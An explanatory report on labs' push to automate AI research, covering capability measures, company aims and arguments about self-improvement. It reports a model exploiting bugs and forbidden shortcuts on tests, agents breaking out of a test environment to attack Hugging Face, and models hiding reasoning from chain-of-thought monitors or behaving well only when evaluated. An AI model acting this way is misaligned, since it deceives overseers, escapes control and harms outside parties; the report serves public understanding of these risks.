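# Automating AI research: the laboratories' goal and the threshold of self-sustaining improvement

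## How AI models are developed and what automating that work means

Automated AI research is the use of AI agents to do the work of developing AI models. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code and using other software. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, already give agents much of their programming and a growing share of their experiments. The practice matters outside those companies because a better model may help researchers build the next one sooner, and that one may help with the one after. Some people in the field expect this feedback to carry AI past human ability in most subjects, while others expect little more than a strong productivity tool. Much of their disagreement is about which parts of the work AI can take over.

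### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its development starts with pretraining, in which engineers train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and code. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each error, until it predicts well. The network then holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further.

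Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from a kind of further training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains that the model writes text leading to an answer that a program can check, and training then makes the model more likely to write the sort of text that led to correct answers. The method suits code, because a program can test whether code works, but it is poorly suited to choosing a new research direction, because nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly. Throughout development, developers evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed marking rules, and they test it for dangerous abilities before release.

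OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, data, human labour and computing power as inputs to AI development. The computing power comes from specialised chips. Developers need it both for large training runs and for the experiments behind further progress, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development. These two uses compete with each other. The experiments produce ideas, and good ideas yield algorithmic progress, meaning more capability from the same computing power.

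Most new ideas in AI research are small. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) come years apart, and that in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic has an interest in describing research this way, because its own product does this kind of incremental work well.

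### One idea, followed through six phases

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks, and for the United States they take the tasks from O\*NET, a database covering about 1,000 occupations. Its entries, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, are too broad for AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

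In a hypothetical example, a researcher is training a model with reinforcement learning, and the model attempts each practice problem many times. She notices that it solves some problems on every attempt and others on none. She suspects that both kinds waste computing time because they offer no contrast between good and bad attempts to learn from, so she wants to skip them.

Her team has forty other ideas and enough chips to try five this month. Somebody has to *decide* which to try, using what researchers call taste, a judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Next she *designs* a test that trains two small models with the same computing power, one with the filter and one without, and compares them on unseen problems. To *build* it, she writes the filter, fits it into the training code and prepares the scoring. *Running* the experiment then means starting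 both jobs, watching for trouble and restarting whatever stalls. Epoch AI also includes in this category maintaining the large computer clusters and the service that delivers finished models to users.

The model trained on the filtered data scores two points higher. She then *analyses* that result. The gain may be noise, or the filter may have removed a kind of hard problem that the test set doesn't contain. What works on a small model may also fail on one a hundred times larger. Finally, she *communicates* the result in a memo, and the people planning the next large training run decide whether to adopt the filter. If they do, the next model is slightly better for the same computing power. If that model is also better at programming, the team gets through its next forty ideas a little faster.

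Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of tasks that human researchers do may not suit AI systems. Agents with other ways of passing on results might never need to write memos, and future systems might make progress by methods very different from those of present research.

### Assisting, executing, running the cycle

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where it adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the institute's subjective estimates, but the scale's levels help distinguish three conditions that people often confuse.

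In the first condition, AI assists a person. The researcher writes her filter with a model suggesting code, and she directs the work and reviews all of it. This is a 2 on the scale. In the second, AI does a task under direction. She asks an agent to find out whether the filter helps, and it returns two trained models, a comparison and a draft memo. This is a 4 because she set the question, can correct the agent's course and approves what it delivers. In the third, AI runs the whole cycle. Agents identify the wasted problems, choose this idea over the forty others, test it and add it to their successor's training run.

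The scale understates the step from the second condition to the third because it rates each task separately. A company could reach 5 on fifty of the sixty tasks and still have to wait for a person to decide what to try next.

Most real work in late 2026 falls under the first two conditions. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the cluster and a few lines of text. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. The result was impressive, but Claude was executing a task under direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data,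 people at Anthropic told it that research advanced mainly with AI's help and much less through fully autonomous contributions.

AI agents' ability also varies sharply between related tasks. In OpenAI's internal figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single percentage for "research automated" would hide these differences.

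### Good's argument and the meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The argument for caring about the third condition dates to 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

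A machine that can design a better machine is not enough for an explosion, which also requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of attempts to state the idea. One is the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, something similar to what Good had assumed without arguing for it.

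The phrase now in fashion, recursive self-improvement or RSI, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He attached it to a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Current usage is much looser. In a note for METR, two of its researchers sort the users into camps:

- For the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models counts as RSI.
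- Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, keeps the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising.
- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

Writers do not always use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a single sense. OpenAI defines it in the loosest sense, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, but says in the same report that it does not mean to signal an intention to pursue "full RSI". In his June 2026 newsletter, Clark distinguished "maximalist" RSI, which is autonomous, from "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity. Terms are also used inconsistently in the research literature. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang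 and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" group together fundamentally different ambitions.

The sentence "recursive self-improvement has begun" can be trivially true or plainly false, depending on the definition. In the loosest sense, it is true once a model saves a researcher some time. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet" in the autonomous sense. In Lambert's sense, it is a claim about rates of progress, which have to be measured. The METR researchers gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

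### The time horizon

Measuring that requires a scale for capability, and two are widely used. METR introduced the first in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image-recognition model takes about four hours. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's 50% time horizon is the human time for tasks it completes half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may itself take more or less than 12 hours on such a task.

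The readings below up to February 2026 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The next two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and the latest comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
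| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | first half of 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about one work week |

Faisal puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase in length per year. The earlier trend, with a doubling time of seven months, meant an increase of a little over threefold per year.

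The recent rows are much less reliable than the early ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, warned against taking the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. The suite had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long they would take humans instead of measuring it, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR (2026) also caught that model exploiting bugs and forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's range in the table is enormous because the estimate depends on how those attempts are counted.

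METR responded with a larger suite of tasks, which it presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the rows above it. It also includes tasks that require judgement, on which the models did poorly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

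Even in programming, an agent with a one-week horizon can't necessarily take over a week of somebody's job. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore around two or three hours for that work, compared with about forty on METR's suite. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster.

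Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the excuse is inadequate. He estimates that the time horizon on real internal work at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the trend from June to October. His multiples are shaky because he adjusted the OpenAI data himself and inferred the benchmark figures from other scores. But OpenAI's unadjusted numbers are also consistent with his basic objection that the chart overstates what agents can do unaided inside a laboratory.

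### The capability index

A single benchmark stops being informative once models approach full marks. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic maintains its own version, the AECI.

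Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI in the latest published comparison, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong, who works at Epoch AI, also gave these two and four other models real tasks from the institute's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length. The two measures support each other less than they appear to, because both rest largely on tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much. In the six-phase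 cycle, deciding and analysing are harder to check than building.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, since a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. This objection does not affect rankings, but it may undermine claims about speed, including METR's finding that Anthropic's index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Comparing the two rates assumes that a one-point rise represents the same gain in ability at the top of the scale as lower down.

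## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they are aiming for, and why

OpenAI has given dates for automating its own research. In a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he would rather build an automated researcher and define what that means than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

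The term "automated researcher" also needs a definition, and OpenAI's descriptions of it have changed. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented the roadmap on the same livestream, and The Decoder summarised his remarks in *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. In March, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the plan again. The last row of the table below follows OpenAI's own report of 6 September 2026.

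| Date | The intern | The researcher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significantly accelerates human research | Fully autonomous, runs independent research projects | The Decoder |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous", handles tasks that would take a person a few days | A full multi-agent research system | Heaven |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment | OpenAI |

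The word "autonomous" appears in both earlier accounts, while OpenAI's September definitions put people in charge of both systems. Journalists' paraphrasing may explain some of the difference. The difference matters because a system that runs whole projects by itself would take over choosing and judging research, while a supervised one might not. OpenAI could announce success in March 2028 with either kind of system.

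In the September report OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the intern goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition is also easy to satisfy. It includes no success rate, so a system that finishes only one in five tasks lasting a few days could qualify. It also allows human direction, which can include a lot of help, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

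The claim may still be true, since interns do well-defined work under direction and OpenAI's agents do a good deal of that. But meeting the September deadline is weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the 2028 one, at least if the researcher is to be autonomous. An autonomous researcher would have to judge which ideas and results to pursue, and OpenAI reports that people still do this.

### Whether Anthropic and Google share the goal

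Anthropic's aim is less clear. In its June report, the company describes a trend towards delegating more of the work to Claude. A timeline of its working practices ends with a stage named "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", in which agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic calls this outcome possible but not inevitable. It thinks AI will most likely do much of the development while people continue to set directions and judge results.

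Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific about timing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI autonomously building its next generation "may be only 1–2 years away". This is a forecast and doesn't commit the company to anything.

The closest thing to a declared aim is in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That is one critic's summary, and the phrase could mean anything from today's heavily assisted engineering to agents that train their own successors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warns in the filing that this practice could let models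 replicate their flaws in future models, where people would struggle to find or fix them.

A few weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes him as calling this dangerous and ill-advised for any company. The filing and the essay are compatible if Anthropic means to automate most of the work but keep people involved. But Amodei writes that a principled way to draw that line is still needed, so it's unclear where Anthropic would stop.

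Google has also worked on AI that improves AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes. This is recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense. Building such a tool doesn't commit Google to automating the rest of AI research, or to a date for doing so.

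### Competition, cheaper intelligence and defence

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains OpenAI's goal by saying he believes that working towards recursive self-improvement is the only way to remain at the frontier. He compares the goal with the company's decision, around 2017, to seek far more computing power than it had planned for. Automated research would extend that commitment to computing power, since the chips that train models would also run the AI researchers.

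Good researchers are scarce and expensive. Transformer reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure people from rivals, and cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands of copies. The companies also have a more ordinary commercial motive. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors its revenue depends on new models, and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases.

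This reasoning is hard to fault for a single company, but it works much less well as a justification for the industry, because every company can use it and all of them can then speed up without any getting ahead. It also assumes that automation makes research as a whole much faster. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to increase more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' effort.

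Amodei worries about states as well as companies, and thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models better against theft. Those measures could preserve a lead without anyone doing research faster, so the argument supports staying ahead of China more than it supports automating research as quickly as possible.

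OpenAI also argues that automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence, so that people worldwide can benefit. Its report gives no estimate of how far costs would fall, or how much of the fall would come from automated researchers rather than the efficiency work that laboratories do anyway. Much of the benefit would also depend on what happens outside the laboratory. For example, Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

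Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a reason to want capable AI in medicine, but it doesn't follow that AI should work on AI first. Improving AI for a particular science can even compete for attention with automating AI research. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but says it doesn't prioritise this because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

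Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks society will need powerful, trustworthy AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

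That charge of circularity does not apply if a company takes its rivals' models as given and builds defences against them. The company's argument is weaker when its own models are among the threats, as they were in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Whether alignment research could keep up

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend and to keep to human values. Of the reasons given for automating AI research, this would be the strongest if it held. If agents sped up alignment as much as they sped up everything else, faster progress would at least not leave safety further behind.

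Capability is easier to score than alignment. A researcher who wants a more capable model can run each variant on a benchmark and keep the best one, and agents can repeat this thousands of times. Researchers seldom have such a score for alignment. Pachocki wants future models to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, but any test of this is a kind of supervision. In its prospectus, which Wang and Soni quote, Anthropic concedes that models may be aware of its evaluations and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. An agent trying to raise an alignment score might produce a model that only behaves well in tests.

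Pachocki accepts much of this. He writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, and that alignment may not make enough progress relative to general intelligence. His remark about measurement concerns what models learn, so applying it to the speed of alignment research is a natural inference.

Safety could get worse even if alignment research sped up, as long as capability research sped up more. If agents made capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, a generation of models that used to take a year would take three months. In those three months, researchers would complete what used to be six months of alignment work, so each generation would arrive with half as much alignment work behind it as before.

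Better models can also weaken existing safety methods. OpenAI's main bet for checking alignment is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while working toward an answer. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

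A serious reply to the objection is that alignment and capability have often advanced together. Pachocki cites chain-of-thought monitoring, which advances in reasoning models made possible, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 also gives this reply some support. Its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

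But people had chosen a problem with clear lower and upper bounds on performance and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do alignment research once somebody has turned it into a scored problem. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can turn the most important parts of alignment into scored problems.

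The benefit also depends on how much of the new research capacity goes to alignment. According to Wang and Soni, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing power in a sample week in July. Safety work may need less computing power than other research, so the figure is only a rough measure of priorities. Still, if alignment were the main reason for automating research, a laboratory would probably direct much of the automated labour towards it.

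### Building it while asking for a slower pace

OpenAI acknowledges it does not yet know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

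Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days after Pachocki's essay, giving two reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

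Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and also promised to admit evaluators.

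Both men continue to build what they want the industry to approach more slowly. Pachocki explains this by separating what OpenAI must do to stay at the frontier from what he thinks researchers should do collectively. Anthropic similarly argues that a laboratory that pauses alone changes who leads but does much less to slow the field. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Such a pause is hard to arrange because companies can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and a laboratory that cheated could take the lead.

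Amodei gives another reason to be in front, which is that a leading company can push its rivals towards safer practices. For instance, it can attract recruits who then tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that this is in tension with safety, because being ahead also accelerates the field.

This position is coherent, but a company can hold it indefinitely while waiting for the others. A better test is what the company will give up on its own. On 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it applies a new frontier model to research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

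Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly small. He calculates that if there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. The delay would be shorter if work progressed during the waits, and Anthropic's promise lets it keep using older models. He wants the company to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA), because he believes anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

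Häggström's conclusion depends on judging that the present course is likely to end in catastrophe and that having Anthropic among the leading developers doesn't make catastrophe less likely. Amodei rejects both judgements. Some former Anthropic staff are closer to Häggström on the danger. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

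Critics also point to financial incentives. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved commercial tension between calling for restraint and preparing a share offering. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants shareholders to pay for increasingly autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up. The company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's first essay.

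A cynic could take the warnings as advertising for a powerful product, or as a bid for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Amodei knows that people accuse Anthropic of both. The prospectus doesn't settle whether the warnings are sincere. Its long list of dangers is weak evidence that they are, because companies commonly disclose many risks before they sell shares. But Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, which would be an odd choice if the company were using fear to attract investors.

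The commercial pressure exists whether or not the warnings are sincere. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The company therefore needs a lot of future revenue, and it says revenue depends on new models. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait. Investors don't seem to have expected the wait to cost Anthropic much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

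## The claim that automated research is the likeliest route to superintelligence

Some people in the field think automated research is the likeliest way for AI to become superintelligent. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this route in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, and other writers have since added to it. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

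1. AI research is digital work, so an agent can do it entirely on a computer.
2. Programs can check much of this work automatically, so developers can train agents to do it well.
3. Developers can copy a capable agent many times and run the copies in parallel.
4. The agents' research yields better methods, and better methods yield better agents.
5. AI will therefore take over AI research before most other work, and the feedback will then carry AI past human ability.

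The conclusion combines the claim that AI will take over the research with the claim that it will then improve quickly. The first could be true without the second if each advance made the next one much harder to find.

### Digital work that a program can check

Aschenbrenner points out that people can do the whole cycle of AI research on a computer, whereas much of biology depends on laboratory work. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, mentions two exceptions in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Some research needs new data from the physical world, such as recordings for training robots. AI laboratories also divide scarce chips among research directions through argument and office politics, which Ball expects to be much harder to automate than coding.

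These exceptions don't affect most work on language models. But accountants and translators also work on computers, so being digital can't explain why AI research would be automated first. Part of the explanation may be that AI companies know their own work best. One researcher at a frontier company told Field, Douglas and Krueger for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the companies have far less expertise in every other field than in AI.

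Checking matters more, because models improve fastest at tasks that a program can grade. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) shares the company's view that most progress comes from this kind of incremental engineering. He infers that even uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with original ideas.

Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest breakthroughs were very simple, such as the residual connection, which just adds a layer's input to its output. This is weaker support than it looks, because a simple idea can still be hard to find. A program can check whether a network trains better with a residual connection, but it can't identify which of a thousand equally simple changes a researcher should try first without a lot of computation.

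In 15 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student said that training might not fix this, because models tend to learn what is typical of their data, and most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously.

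A reader of Import AI, Clark's newsletter, commented that the best researchers he knows spend about 20% of their time on execution and 80% on choosing what to do. This is one person's impression, but if it were right, agents that did all the execution instantly but didn't help with the choosing would make such a researcher only 1.25 times as fast. In a reply to another reader, Clark conceded that evidence of AI having paradigm-shifting insights is thin. The checking premise therefore supports automating the building and running of experiments much better than automating the choice of experiments.

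### Many copies, and better ones

Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, day and night. A company would train one agent and copy it instead of recruiting and teaching each one. He expected this roughly million-fold increase in effort to make algorithmic progress only about ten times as fast, because the copies would share a limited supply of chips for experiments. On the trend he used, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so a decade's progress in one year would make them 100,000 times as efficient.

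Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling objection. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute less to progress at the frontier than we would expect if extra researchers made such a difference. One possible explanation is that academics lack chips, which would hurt Aschenbrenner's case because his automated researchers would be short of chips too. Another is that academics don't know the companies' unpublished methods, which a company's own agents would know. Bradbury's comparison shows that the number of researchers is a poor guide to the speed of research, but it doesn't refute the argument.

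Another weakness of copies is that they are alike. Salvaggio argues that agents with the same training tend to choose similar tasks, whereas self-improvement needs varied input. A million copies of one researcher might all overlook the same idea. He thinks variety could be automated, but that this is a different problem from having many agents work on tasks that a program can grade.

Even if better methods yield better agents, the size of the speed-up depends on how much the additional research achieves. Ball illustrates the range with a figure from Amodei, who has said that individual laboratories make their methods about four times as efficient each year. If automation gave a laboratory ten times as many researchers and the gains grew in proportion, the yearly improvement would be fortyfold. Ball thinks that is unlikely, because human researchers may already find most of the practical gains.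 Automation might then only double the yearly improvement to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

### Whether a narrow researcher could come first

I. J. Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Aschenbrenner likewise expects AGI to arrive first and then automate AI research. If that order is right, automated research might explain how AI gets from human level to superintelligence, but something else has to bring it to human level.

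More recent versions reverse the order. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which AI is still a long way from doing most jobs but is especially good at coding and AI research. Ten million digital researchers improve their own algorithms in a data centre while daily life goes on as before, so the public gets no early warning from mass unemployment.

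The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the two stages Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a SAR as an AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

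Models are already far better at programming than at much ordinary office work, which gives the narrow-first view some support. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that present models could not automate all white-collar work because they lack basic abilities to learn. Yet in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

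A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that models could get stuck in areas where they lack competence, and that the self-improvement loop would work better once their abilities became more uniform.

The dispute depends largely on what research taste is. Aschenbrenner describes an intern who kept proposing experiments, and a senior colleague who predicted the results without running them. The colleague had learned to do this from years of trying things out. If taste is mostly this ability, developers could train a model to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments, and a narrow AI researcher could arrive before AGI. If taste also depends on broad judgement about which problems matter, developers may need something close to AGI before they can automate the whole research cycle. Agents' success at coding doesn't show which is true, because coding is the part of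 research that needs the least taste.

### Rival routes

AI could also pass human level while people did most of the important research, for example if companies kept adding computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI companies' computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, which would raise capability even if the pace of research stayed the same. Returns to computing power also diminish. Ball's rule of thumb is that raising a model's reliability from 90% to 99% takes ten times the computing power, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another ten times. But he also expected the huge new data centres to bring a jump in capability by themselves, just as laboratories began to deploy automated researchers. If both happen together, observers could easily credit automation with gains that came from the added computing power.

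A second rival route is for human researchers to invent a new paradigm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best-known advocate of the view that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, agents that refine language models will speed up work on the wrong kind of system.

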